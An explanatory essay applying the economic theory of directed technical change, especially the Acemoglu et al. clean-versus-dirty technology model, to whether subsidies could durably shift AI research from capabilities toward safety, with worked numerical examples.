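# Directed technical change as a model for steering AI research toward safety

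## How economists explain the direction of research

Directed technical change is the branch of growth economics that explains why research goes into one technology rather than another. Economists in this field argue that profit incentives and past research decide which technologies get improved. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the modern version of the theory in the late 1990s to explain wages. Other economists have since applied it to energy, to study how to move research away from fossil fuels and toward technologies that could replace them. Similarly, some people want a larger share of artificial intelligence (AI) research to go into making AI systems safe, and the theory offers a way to study what this shift would cost and whether it would last.

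### Dear inputs and large markets

The basic idea is much older than Acemoglu's work. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks suggested that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. For example, when oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, companies invested in more efficient cars and heating systems.

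Hicks's idea leaves out something that matters a good deal to an inventor, which is the number of buyers. Working out a new design costs the same whether ten firms use it or ten thousand do. Acemoglu (1997), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, put this fact at the centre of his theory. (A journal published the paper in 1998, which is the date economists usually give it.)

Acemoglu wanted to explain why American college graduates' pay advantage over other workers grew in the 1980s, when graduates were more plentiful than ever. Their relative supply rose by 11.6 percentage points between 1970 and 1990. A larger supply of workers usually lowers their pay, and the graduates' advantage did fall during the 1970s, but in the 1980s it climbed back past its old level. He argued that a workforce with more graduates is a bigger market for the tools graduates use, so inventors turned to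 making those tools, which made graduates worth more to employers. He found a milder version of the pattern earlier in the century. American high-school graduation rates doubled in the 1910s, and the pay advantage of a high-school education dropped sharply. In the 1920s supply grew even faster, yet the advantage levelled off and began to rise a little.

Acemoglu argues that new technologies favour educated workers because people designed them to. He points out that computers aren't inherently tools for graduates, since supermarket staff and delivery drivers use computers and scanners all day. On the historical question, he says only that the influx of graduates may have caused both the fall and the later rise in the graduate wage premium. The timing fits, but it doesn't rule out that technology would have developed the same way with fewer graduates.

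### Why the leader tends to stay ahead

In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) generalized the argument by separating two forces. The market-size effect draws research toward the technology with the larger market. A programmer with time to write an app for only one kind of phone will pick the kind that most people carry. The price effect draws research toward the technology whose output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. If frost ruins much of the coffee crop, each extra sack that a better picking machine brings in will sell for more, so the machine is worth more to its inventor. Because the market-size effect favours what is abundant and the price effect favours what is scarce, they often work against each other.

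Which of them is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, written ε (epsilon), which measures how readily users replace one input with the other when relative prices change. Butter and margarine are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, because shoppers switch to margarine when the price of butter rises. Cars and tyres are complements, with an elasticity below 1, because people can't make up for expensive tyres by buying more cars.

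The dividing line is 1 because a fall in an input's relative price raises relative spending on it when ε is above 1 and lowers it when ε is below 1. If the price of one input relative to the other is p, users buy the two in a ratio proportional to p^(−ε) and divide their spending in a ratio proportional to p^(1−ε). Suppose research halves p. If ε is 3, users buy eight times as much of the first input relative to the other, and relative spending on it rises fourfold. If ε is 0.5, they buy only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on it falls by roughly 30 percent.

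Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) explain in a review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, that in the standard model the profit from an innovation rises with the revenue of the sector it serves, so researchers work on what users spend money on. When two inputs are substitutes, improving one shifts spending toward it, which attracts more research to it. When they are complements, improving one shifts spending and research toward the other, which has fallen behind.

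Economists call research path dependent when past research in a field makes further research there more productive or more profitable. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous illustrate this with power stations. In an economy that runs on fossil fuels, an engineer who improves a component of a fossil-fuel plant has a much larger market than one who improves part of a solar panel. The next engineer therefore works on the fossil-fuel plant as well, and the gap between the two technologies widens. This can happen even if no engineer prefers fossil fuels or overlooks their drawbacks, because each is responding to the size of the market.

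A spillover is knowledge made in one field that raises productivity in another. For example, electronics companies improved lithium-ion batteries to run camcorders and laptops, and carmakers later put the same kind of battery into cars. Spillovers can weaken path dependence because a lagging field can borrow from the leading one. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that strong enough spillovers allow the two fields to grow together.

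An externality is a harm or benefit to others that the decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for. Smoke from a neighbour's wood stove is a harmful externality. Invention tends to create a helpful one. For example, someone who improves a solar panel also gives every later inventor a better panel to start from, without being paid for it. This is the usual economic case for subsidising research of any kind. It also supports subsidising a particular kind of research when most of its benefit lies in the future.

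### Safety research and capabilities research

The two directions of interest in AI research are capabilities and safety. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Safety research includes alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.

Both definitions rest on what the work is meant to do, and some work does both. One example is research that tries to forecast when AI systems will gain new abilities. Developers could use good forecasts to prepare safeguards in time, but one respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that the same research would enable capability advances that could offset the safety benefit. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen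 (2024) counts himself among many people who think that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than humans, and may have done harm on balance.

Because safety and capabilities research overlap, some of the money spent on safety also buys capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a fixed rule for dividing an AI company's computing power before learning how well safety research works. Among the rules tested in the paper's numerical illustration, committing early does little harm unless safety work also advances capability.

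The market would pay for some safety research anyway. Nielsen describes a "safety loop" that works well when customers are exposed to a danger immediately and can see it. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year. The aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for AI. Firms that build products on a provider's model bear costs when the model is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. Because the paper's economic model assumes that the firms are all alike, it shows that such an incentive can exist but not how strong it is in practice.

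The loop works badly when the harm falls on third parties, arrives late, or is hard to measure, and the gravest harms feared from AI have at least one of these features. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh describes two stocks, one of dangerous capability and one of defensive capacity. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build dangerous capability, because it brings profit or strategic advantage. They have weaker reasons to invest in defense, since much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the shortfall is probably worst in exploratory safety research, where the costs are fixed and upfront and the knowledge spreads to everyone.

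Competition may further disadvantage safety research. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), fierce rivalry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives developers reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities. It also leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with AI systems of any given level before newer ones replace them.

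In this theory, the market for safety research is smaller than its value to society. Whether research will lock into capabilities, as it can lock into fossil fuels, also depends on whether safety and capabilities are substitutes. There is a real case that they are complements, since customers may want a system that is both capable and safe.

### Bostrom's proposal

People worried about dangerous technology had been thinking about the direction of research for some time, mostly without this theory. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea differential technological development, meaning slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Despite the similar name, this is a proposal about what people should do, whereas directed technical change is economists' theory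 of what researchers will do.

Bostrom thought it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology that could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but for tiny machines that copy themselves and destroy whatever they touch, a single breach could end humanity. People can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he thought they should try to develop vaccines and antiviral drugs early and delay biological weapons as long as possible.

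Nielsen, who is sympathetic to the idea, finds it hard to say which technologies belong on which side. A defensive missile shield may make a country readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, and its rivals know that. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the enemy. Judgements also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. He reaches no firm conclusion, but he recommends that funders keep checking whether a line of work really reduces risk and get independent opinions from a range of sources. This uncertainty is a problem for a subsidy, which needs a rule for who gets the money.

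He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. Opponents of nuclear power never got a general ban, but they plausibly made some reactor types too expensive for anyone to develop. Public opinion and policy can therefore change a technology's commercial potential.

Later work moved closer to economics. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues used low-emission technology as their model of how the timing of innovations can prevent harm. They propose this approach for risks from emerging technologies such as synthetic biology and AI, and renamed it in the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

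Bostrom's proposal sets out a desirable order of events, but it doesn't explain why researchers would have an incentive to follow that order when other work pays more, or what they would do once a government or a philanthropist stopped paying them to follow it. The theory of directed technical change helps with both questions. In its best-known application, a model with a clean and a dirty sector, a subsidy that is large enough and lasts long enough can put the clean technology ahead, after which researchers keep working on it for profit without further subsidy. This holds only if the two technologies are good enough substitutes.

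### What the theory would have to answer for AI

The most immediate question is how large a subsidy it would take to move researchers from capabilities to safety. Advocates have proposed target shares, such as the call by Bengio and others, cited by Gan, for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But a government can't work out from a target share how much it must pay to reach it.

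The technology gap is the ratio of the leading sector's productivity to the lagging sector's, and a tipping point is the gap at which unsubsidised research switches from one sector to the other. If AI has such a point, it would matter a great deal where it lies and whether delay is moving the field away from it. A temporary subsidy, one that ends on a date or when some condition is met, is attractive only if the research it pays for continues afterwards.

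There are four kinds of evidence about what determines the direction of research. Formal theory can show that a tipping point follows from certain assumptions, but usually not where it is. Simulations produce numerical estimates, which depend heavily on the inputs chosen. Statistical studies of other industries record what researchers did when prices or subsidies changed, though an AI company may not respond as an energy company would. Observations of AI research are directly relevant, but they cover a short period in which many things changed at once.

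The theory has few direct applications to AI safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) connects Bostrom's idea to growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which inventors choose between conventional and safety technology, but those models are about dangerous technology in general. Gan's model is about AI, and he describes it as a quantitative form of differential technological development. However, a regulator in the model decides how to divide the computing power, so it can't be used to predict where profit would lead researchers if they chose for themselves. Most of the questions above can be answered only by working from economists' models of energy or wages and arguing separately that their assumptions apply to AI safety.

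## The clean and dirty technology model, step by step

Much of the later work on redirecting research builds on a climate change model from *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012). In the model, an economy can produce goods with a clean or a dirty technology, and the dirty one is more advanced but does damage that nobody pays for. The paper examines whether a government can move research to the clean technology, and whether research will stay there once the government stops paying. The model was designed with energy in mind, and applying it to AI takes further assumptions, but its equations are simple enough to work through with a calculator.

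### Inputs, machines and scientists

Firms in the model make a single final good from two inputs, one clean and one dirty. Wind power and coal power would have a high elasticity of substitution, ε, provided that someone can store the wind power and move it cheaply to where people need it. If Y_c and Y_d are the amounts of the clean and dirty inputs, output of the final good is

Y = [Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

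Each sector makes its input with workers and machines. A share α of the sector's income goes to machines, and the authors set α at one third. Workers can move freely between the sectors. A sector's productivity, written A_c or A_d, is the average quality of its machines.

The economy also has a fixed number of scientists. At the start of each period, every scientist picks a sector and is randomly assigned a machine in it. She improves the machine with probability η (eta), and a success raises its quality by a fraction γ (gamma). If all the scientists work on dirty machines, dirty productivity grows by γη per period and clean productivity doesn't grow. For example, if 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success doubles a machine's quality, dirty productivity grows by 2 percent per period.

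A successful scientist gets a patent that lasts one period, during which only she can sell the improved machine. Later scientists build on her design without paying her, so she cares only about this period's profits and has no reason to consider which sector will be larger in twenty years.

The quality of the environment, S, falls with dirty output and partly recovers by itself:

S next period = (1 + δ) × S − ξ × Y_d

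Here δ is the rate of recovery and ξ is the damage from each unit of dirty input. S can't rise above its level in an unpolluted environment. If S falls to zero, it stays there, which is called an environmental disaster in the paper.

### What makes one kind of research pay better

A scientist compares what she can expect to earn in each sector. The ratio of expected profit from clean research, Π_c, to expected profit from dirty research, Π_d, is

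Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

In this equation, p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers in each sector, and A is the productivity each sector inherits from the previous period. The price term is the price effect, and the labor term is the market-size effect, since a sector with more workers buys more machines. The last term is the direct productivity effect. A successful innovation raises a machine's quality by a fixed percentage, so it adds more to a machine that is already good.

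A numerical example shows how the terms combine. This example and the others below are not in the paper. They come from putting simple values into its equations, with α = 1/3 and, unless stated otherwise, equal success rates and 2 percent progress per period. Suppose that ε is 3 and the technology gap is 10, meaning that dirty machines are on average ten times as good as clean ones. The clean input then costs about 4.6 times as much as the dirty one, and the price effect multiplies the relative profit from clean research by 10. The direct productivity effect divides it by 10. The market-size effect divides it by about 21.5, because the dirty sector employs about 21.5 workers for every worker in the clean sector.

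The price effect and the direct productivity effect cancel in this example, and they would do so at any other gap. A sector with worse machines has to charge more for its input, and in the model p_c/p_d is always equal to (A_c/A_d)^(−(1−α)). Apart from progress made during the current period, only the market-size effect is left. When Acemoglu and colleagues replace prices and workers with the productivities that determine them, they get

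Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × [(1+γη_c s_c)/(1+γη_d s_d)]^(−φ−1) × (A_c/A_d)^(−φ)

where φ = (1−α)(1−ε), and s_c and s_d are the shares of scientists in each sector. The middle term accounts for progress in the current period and is usually close to 1, so most of the action is in the last term.

The sign of φ (phi) determines which sector attracts research. If ε is above 1, φ is negative and research pays better in the more productive sector, because that sector's cheaper input attracts more spending. If ε is below 1, φ is positive and research pays better in the lagging sector.

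With a gap of 10 and ε at 3, every scientist therefore chooses dirty research. By the next period the gap is 10.2 and dirty research is even more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the inputs are substitutes and the dirty sector starts far enough ahead, all research stays in that sector unless someone intervenes. Dirty output then grows without limit, so a disaster is certain. They note that if ε is at least 1/(1−α), the disaster also comes sooner than it would if scientists chose their sector at random and both technologies advanced at the same pace.

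Hemous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, link the slow development of green technologies to the lack of a balanced growth path, on which clean and dirty technologies would keep advancing together.

### Where research tips

Research tips toward the clean sector when the profit ratio passes 1. If the success rates are equal, the tipping point is a technology gap of about 1, where the two sectors are about equally productive. If the subsidy ends when the clean sector has reached only 90 percent of the dirty sector's productivity, all of the clean sector's scientists leave.

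The tipping point moves if one kind of research is easier. Suppose that attempts to improve clean machines succeed twice as often. At ε = 3 the tipping point is then a gap of about 1.7, so the clean sector can attract scientists while it is still well behind. At ε = 10 the tipping point moves only to about 1.1, because buyers switch so readily that even a small lead gives the dirty sector most of the market. At ε = 1.5 it moves to about 8. To locate a tipping point, one therefore has to know the elasticity and how productive research is in each field, not just how far behind a technology is.

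Near the tipping point, the outcome can also depend on what scientists expect each other to do. When other scientists improve clean machines, the clean input gets cheaper and the clean sector grows. The sector's growth raises the profit from a new clean machine, but the lower price reduces what the machine earns per worker who uses it. If ε is above (2−α)/(1−α), which is 2.5 here, growth has the larger effect, so each scientist wants to work in the sector the others choose. All-clean and all-dirty research can then both be equilibria, where no scientist gains by switching alone.

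In a third equilibrium, scientists split between the sectors so that both are equally profitable. Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, points out that this equilibrium is unstable, because if one scientist moves, the sector she joins becomes more profitable than the one she left, and others have reason to follow her. In the journal version, *A comment on innovation with multiple equilibria*, he connects the problem to increasing returns to research. The 2012 paper doesn't say which of the equilibria will occur.

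Without a subsidy, this ambiguity arises only when the clean sector's productivity is close to the dirty sector's, within about half a percent at ε = 3 and about 1.7 percent at ε = 10. A subsidy makes clean research competitive at a much larger gap, and the ambiguity then appears there. A government could therefore offer a subsidy that would keep scientists in clean research if they were already there, but that doesn't get any of them to move from dirty research.

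### How large the subsidy must be and how long it must last

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a subsidy that tops up the profits from clean research. At a rate q, a scientist who would have earned 1 earns 1 + q. When ε is at least (2−α)/(1−α), clean research is the only equilibrium if

1 + q > (1+γη_d)^(−φ−1) × (η_d/η_c) × (A_d/A_c)^(−φ)

(For a lower ε, the first factor becomes (1+γη_c)^(φ+1), and the condition is "at least" instead of "more than".) The last factor, the technology gap raised to the power −φ, largely determines the size of the subsidy. At ε = 3 the power is 4/3, so a gap of 10 requires a subsidy of about 21 times the profits from clean research. At ε = 10 the power is 6, and the same gap requires more than a million times those profits.

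The government has to keep paying until the clean sector is past the tipping point. The subsidy lasts D periods, where D is the smallest whole number for which, at the end of those periods,

A_c/A_d > (1+γη_d)^((φ+1)/φ) × (η_c/η_d)^(1/φ)

(For a lower ε, the first factor is (1+γη_c)^(−(φ+1)/φ), again with "at least".) Only the clean sector advances while the subsidy lasts, so with 2 percent progress per period, the gap shrinks by about 2 percent each period. Closing a gap of 10 and putting the clean sector slightly ahead takes 117 periods. If a period is a year, the subsidy has to last more than a century.

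| ε | Technology gap | Smallest subsidy at the start, as a multiple of clean research profits | Periods of subsidy | Periods needed for one period's usual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 20.7 | 117 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 36 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 million | 118 | 99 |
| 10 | 2 | 70 | 36 | 19 |

The first two rows of the table are two points on the same path. An economy that starts with a gap of 10 reaches a gap of 2 after 81 periods of subsidy. By then the government can offer 1.5 times clean profits instead of 20.7 times, but it must continue the subsidy for another 36 periods. If it stopped after 100 periods, with the clean sector at 72 percent of the dirty sector's productivity, every scientist would go back to dirty research, and in another 100 periods the gap would be 10 again.

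Faster progress makes the subsidy much shorter but barely changes its starting rate. If the sector with the scientists advanced by 20 percent per period instead of 2 percent, the subsidy would last 13 periods instead of 117, and its starting rate would rise from 20.7 to 21.9.

The table shows that, for a given technology gap, research is much harder to redirect when the clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. But economists usually can't observe the gap and have to infer it from market shares, as Acemoglu and colleagues do for fossil and non-fossil energy. When inputs are close substitutes, a small technology gap is enough to explain a large difference in market share. Suppose the dirty sector employs 21.5 times as many workers as the clean one. At ε = 3 this implies a gap of 10, but at ε = 10 it implies a gap of only about 1.7. With this smaller gap, the subsidy starts at about 23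 times clean profits, close to the figure for ε = 3, and lasts 27 periods instead of 117.

Wiskich thinks the condition for making clean research the only equilibrium overstates what a government must pay. He proposes a lower bound, the subsidy rate at which no scientist would leave the clean sector if everyone were already there. In the example with a gap of 10, using this bound reduces the rate only from 20.7 to 20.4 at ε = 3, but from 1.1 million to about 906,000 at ε = 10.

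His upper bound is the subsidy rate at which scientists would earn as much if they all moved to the clean sector as they would if they all stayed in the dirty one. It assumes that they or their employers can talk to each other and move together. In the paper's high-elasticity climate case, he finds that the initial subsidy is about 25 percent larger at this upper bound than at the lower one. He grants that a government may need the still higher rate to get scientists out of dirty research in the first place, but he doubts it would have to pay that much in practice. His bounds therefore make the most sense where researchers can coordinate, and the original condition is the safer guide if each of them waits to see what the others do.

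### A high rate on small profits

A subsidy of a million times profits is possible because those profits are tiny. The government never has to raise a scientist's earnings from clean research much above what she could earn from dirty research.

Suppose a researcher could expect $100 from dirty research. With a gap of 10 and ε = 3, clean research would earn her about $4.60, so the government has to add about $95.40 to match it. At ε = 10, she would earn about a hundredth of a cent, so the government has to add nearly the whole $100. Raising ε from 3 to 10 therefore makes the subsidy rate more than 50,000 times higher but increases the payment by less than 5 percent.

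The subsidy's total cost to the economy is modest for the same reason. If 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success doubles a machine's quality, as in the paper's annual figures, only one machine in fifty has a new patent in any given year. With all scientists in the clean sector, the subsidy costs about 0.8 percent of final-good output in the first period at ε = 3, and about 1.1 percent at ε = 10. The cost would be higher if patents lasted longer or inventors earned more from each success.

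In the model, the government raises this money by charging every household a fixed amount, whatever it earns or buys, so the tax doesn't discourage work. Wiskich notes that the subsidies in the paper therefore have no economic cost of their own. A real government would have to use ordinary taxes, which do discourage work and investment, and would need some way to check that the research it pays for is clean.

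### Slow growth and the cost of waiting

Even a subsidy that is free to finance slows the economy down. The scientists have left the sector that produces most of the output, and at first their improvements to clean machines affect very little of what people use. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by counting how many periods the economy needs, once research is clean, to achieve the growth that dirty research would have produced in a single period. Rounded up to a whole number, it is

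T = ln(1 + [(1+γη_d)^(−φ) − 1] × (A_d/A_c)^(−φ)) / (−φ × ln(1+γη_c))

When the gap is 10 and ε is 3, T is 18, so the economy takes 18 periods to grow by the 2 percent it would otherwise have gained in one. When the gap is 2 and ε is still 3, it takes only 3 periods. T also rises with ε, because firms hardly use the worse of two close substitutes, so improving it adds little to output until it has nearly caught up. When ε is 10 and the gap is 10, the economy needs 99 periods to gain that 2 percent.

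Delay is expensive because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. If the government in the first row of the table waits ten periods before acting, the gap grows from 10 to about 12.2, the starting subsidy rises from 20.7 to about 27 times clean profits, and T rises from 18 to 22. The subsidy has to last 127 periods instead of 117, so each period of waiting adds one period of subsidy when success rates are equal. The paper also shows that a wider gap adds more to T when ε is higher, so delay is most expensive where intervention works best.

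### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Moving research to the clean sector may not prevent a disaster, because the damage comes from dirty output rather than dirty research. Whether dirty output falls after the switch depends on ε, and the three cases below lead to very different policies.

The good case, called strong substitutes, is when ε is at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 if α is one third. As clean machines improve, firms replace so much of the dirty input with the clean one that dirty output stops growing in the long run. At ε = 3, it eventually shrinks by about 2 percent per period. Research stays clean after the subsidy ends, so a temporary subsidy prevents a disaster as long as the environment is healthy enough at the start.

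This condition on the environment is demanding when the gap is large. In the example with a gap of 10 and ε at 3, dirty output is still about 80 percent of its starting level after 81 periods of subsidy, and about 61 percent when the subsidy ends after 117 periods. An environment that can't withstand a century of such damage needs something that cuts dirty output directly.

If ε is between 1 and 1/(1−α), the inputs are weak substitutes. A temporary subsidy still moves all research to the clean sector permanently, but dirty output keeps growing. Clean progress makes the final good cheaper to produce, and since the machines in both sectors are made from the final good, the dirty sector gets cheaper machines too. At ε = 1.2, dirty output eventually grows by about 0.4 percent per period, compared with 2 percent if research had stayed in the dirty sector, so it doubles every 175 periods instead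 of every 35. The slower growth delays the disaster considerably, but preventing it requires permanent regulation, such as a tax on the dirty input.

When ε is below 1, the inputs are complements. Research in the lagging sector is then more profitable, so no subsidy is needed to start clean research. At ε = 0.5 and a gap of 10, clean research is about twice as profitable as dirty research. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in their web appendix that scientists work only on clean machines at first, and then on both kinds once the clean sector has caught up. The share working on clean machines settles at η_d/(η_c+η_d), which is one half if the success rates are equal. A temporary subsidy can raise this share for a while but can't change its long-run value. Because firms can't produce more of the final good without more of both inputs, dirty output grows as long as the economy does, and the only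 way to avoid a disaster is to stop long-run growth.

The appendix also compares an economy where clean and dirty inputs are substitutes to one where they are complements, when nobody intervenes. If both start with the same technologies, the economy with substitutes reaches disaster sooner, because all of its research goes into dirty machines. A temporary subsidy can prevent disaster in that economy if the inputs are strong substitutes, but not in the economy with complements.

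The model's results therefore depend almost entirely on ε, which the 2012 paper, *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, doesn't measure. The paper argues that fossil and non-fossil fuels should be close substitutes once people can transport clean energy efficiently, so a reasonable ε should be quite high, and it uses values of 3 and 10 in its climate calculations. A critical comment with the same title calls this choice unrealistic and reports that more realistic parameters lead to very different results.

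### Taxes, patents and other ways to be clean

A government could also redirect research by taxing the dirty input. A tax at rate τ (tau) multiplies the relative profit from clean research by (1+τ)^ε, because buyers move to the clean input and the market for clean machines grows. With ε = 3 and a gap of 10, the tax would have to be about 180 percent to redirect research without a subsidy. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best policy combines a tax to limit current damage with a research subsidy to change what people invent. A tax alone would have to be so high that it would cut production and consumption more than necessary.

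They also show that if society cares enough about the future, the best research subsidy is temporary whenever ε is above 1. The best tax is temporary only if ε is above 1/(1−α).

This emphasis on subsidies depends partly on the one-period patents. Greaker and Heggedal, in *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change*, call that assumption unconventional. When they put long-lived patents into the model, the research subsidy becomes much less important and the carbon tax matters more again. An inventor with a long patent can profit from a market that develops later, so she has some reason to work on clean machines before they sell well. Greaker and Heggedal consider this good news, because taxing emissions is much easier than picking the right technology to support.

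A later paper with a third author, *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change* (Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl, 2018), again concludes that governments should prioritise clean research, even though it lets expected carbon taxes influence research today and assumes that each additional researcher in a field adds less than the one before. The 2017 working paper explains that when most researchers work on clean technology, each one passes on more useful knowledge to the others and runs a greater risk that someone will soon replace her invention. The gap between what an invention is worth to society and what it earns its inventor is therefore largest for clean technologies. This may be a reason to keep some support even after research has tipped toward clean technology.

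The model also assumes that progress in one sector does not help the other. According to the paper, the main results still hold with some spillovers between sectors, as long as a clean sector that is far ahead depends mostly on its own past progress. In another variant, the dirty sector uses a resource that can run out, like oil. Rising extraction costs then push research toward clean machines, and if the inputs are substitutes, the market eventually switches without a subsidy.

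Another change to the model matters more for whether support can be temporary. In the main version, clean machines replace dirty ones. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an economy with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting, for example by adding a filter to a coal plant. Subsidies can still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they lower long-run growth by taking scientists away from raising productivity. A better filter doesn't take customers from the coal plant, so filter research never builds a market that would sustain it after the subsidy ends.

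## Three ways to fit safety research into the model

In the 2012 climate model, clean research improves something that customers can buy in place of the dirty input. AI safety research doesn't always do that. Some of it could lead to a safer kind of system that replaces a less safe kind. Some makes a system more useful to its buyers, as good brakes do for a car. And some protects people who didn't buy the system, such as potential victims of an attack planned with its help. A temporary subsidy has very different chances of working in these three cases.

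The figures below come from putting simple values into the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues. Neither the figures nor this way of dividing up safety research comes from a published study.

Suppose capabilities technology starts out four times as good as safety technology, so the technology gap is 4. Attempts to improve either one succeed equally often. A field that has all the researchers improves by 20 percent a year, and a field that has none stands still. For eight years, a government pays whatever it takes to have every researcher work on safety, then stops. At that point the gap is 0.93, so safety is about 7 percent ahead. The table shows what happens next.

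| What safety research produces | Earnings from safety research for each $100 from capabilities research, at the start | Gap ten years after the subsidy ends | Gap in the same year with no subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer designs that replace less safe ones (ε = 3) | $15 | 0.15 | 106 |
| Part of the product, which customers value in full (ε = 0.5) | $202 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Part of the product, which customers value at half weight (ε = 0.5) | $143 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
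| Protection for people who aren't customers | $0 | 5.8 | 106 |

### Safer designs that do the same job

Two AI systems might both be able to write a company's software, one reasoning in plain text that a person can check and the other in a form that nobody can read. Most customers choose by price and quality, so they will switch if the other system gets better or cheaper. The elasticity of substitution is then well above 1, and the two systems are true counterparts of wind and coal power. The value of 3 in the table is an assumption.

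With a gap of 4, the unreadable systems sell about six times as much as the readable ones. A researcher who could expect $100 from improving unreadable systems would expect only about $15 from improving readable ones, so the government has to add about $85. After eight years of this subsidy, but not after seven, research has passed the tipping point and sales to customers pay for it instead.

As in the energy examples, growth is slow at first. The economy takes five years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in one.

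People's use of the less safe systems also declines gradually, to 64 percent of its starting level when the subsidy ends and 16 percent ten years later. Such a decline would be a large improvement for a pollutant, because the damage depends on the total amount. If a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, the remaining 16 percent might be enough to cause one, and a government would need rules against those systems as well as a subsidy for their replacements.

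All of this assumes that the safer system can do the same job as the less safe one. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a clean alternative that leaves people with less energy, such as a less effective form of transport, is a poor substitute for the dirty one. An AI system that stays safe by refusing whole kinds of work is also a poor substitute, because customers who need that work will keep buying the less safe system, however good the safer one becomes at everything else.

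### Safety as part of the product

Many companies can't make much use of a capable AI system until it follows instructions, keeps their data private and stops inventing facts. Extra capability doesn't make up for failures in these areas, so capability and this kind of safety are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Customers pay for both when they buy the product.

Research therefore goes first to the part that lags behind. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a gap of 4, a researcher who could earn $100 from capabilities would earn $202 from safety. Safety research still pays $124 after everyone has moved to it, so all the researchers work on safety for the first four years without any subsidy. Some then return to capabilities. About 60 percent work on safety by the tenth year, and that share eventually settles at half.

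There is no tipping point here, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. For the first four years, the government would pay for work that companies were going to do anyway.

However, customers pay only for the safety that benefits them. If they give safety half the weight that society would, the gap shrinks from 4 to about 2.8 and stays there. If they give it a quarter, the gap widens to 8. In both cases half of the researchers still end up working on safety, because in the long run the two parts of the product have to improve at the same pace. A company could therefore have a large safety budget and still sell systems that fall well short of what society needs.

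A government could close the remaining gap, but only with a permanent subsidy. If customers give safety half weight, keeping safety as good as capabilities (a gap of 1) takes a subsidy of 41 percent of the profits from safety research. For every $100 available in capabilities research, a safety researcher would earn about $71 from customers and $29 from the government. If the subsidy ended, capabilities would be more than twice as good as safety again within five years.

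The long-run split is also a rough test of whether this case describes real AI research. If a tenth of researchers worked on safety year after year, their attempts would have to succeed nine times as often as attempts in capabilities for the two fields to keep pace. At one third, the share that Bengio and others ask for, they would have to succeed twice as often. If safety researchers don't have such an advantage, a persistently small share suggests that much of safety research isn't something customers pay for as part of the product.

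Better safety of this kind also makes the whole product more attractive, so people use more of it. If the product harms outsiders in ways its buyers don't notice, those harms may grow too.

### Protection for people who aren't customers

Some safety research mainly benefits outsiders. Examples include safeguards that stop a system from helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests that a government inspector could use to find hidden dangers. A customer who paid extra for such work would get only a tiny share of the benefit, and would get nearly the same protection if someone else paid.

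If nobody buys the product, there is no market-size effect, and the elasticity of substitution doesn't matter. Acemoglu and colleagues mention an environmental equivalent, research into geoengineering that would make pollution less damaging or help the environment recover faster. They call these innovations pure public goods and conclude that no research would go into them without intervention, so their model concentrates on technologies that private companies might develop.

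The usual subsidy fails here because it multiplies profits, and this kind of safety research has none. In the climate model, taxing the profits from dirty research would work as well as topping up the profits from clean research. Here, a tax would have to take all the profits from capabilities research before safety research became equally attractive. Instead, a government, a philanthropist or a company that wants to do the work for its own reasons has to pay the safety researchers their full $100. A law that made companies pay for harm to outsiders would create a buyer for protective research, making it more like the safety that customers pay for as part of the product.

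When funding stops, all the researchers go back to capabilities, and eight years later the gap is back to its starting value of 4. Without the funding, it would have been 74 by then. The gap is smaller because the knowledge the researchers produced remains usable after they leave. To keep safety even with capabilities permanently, a funder would have to employ half of all researchers at full cost.

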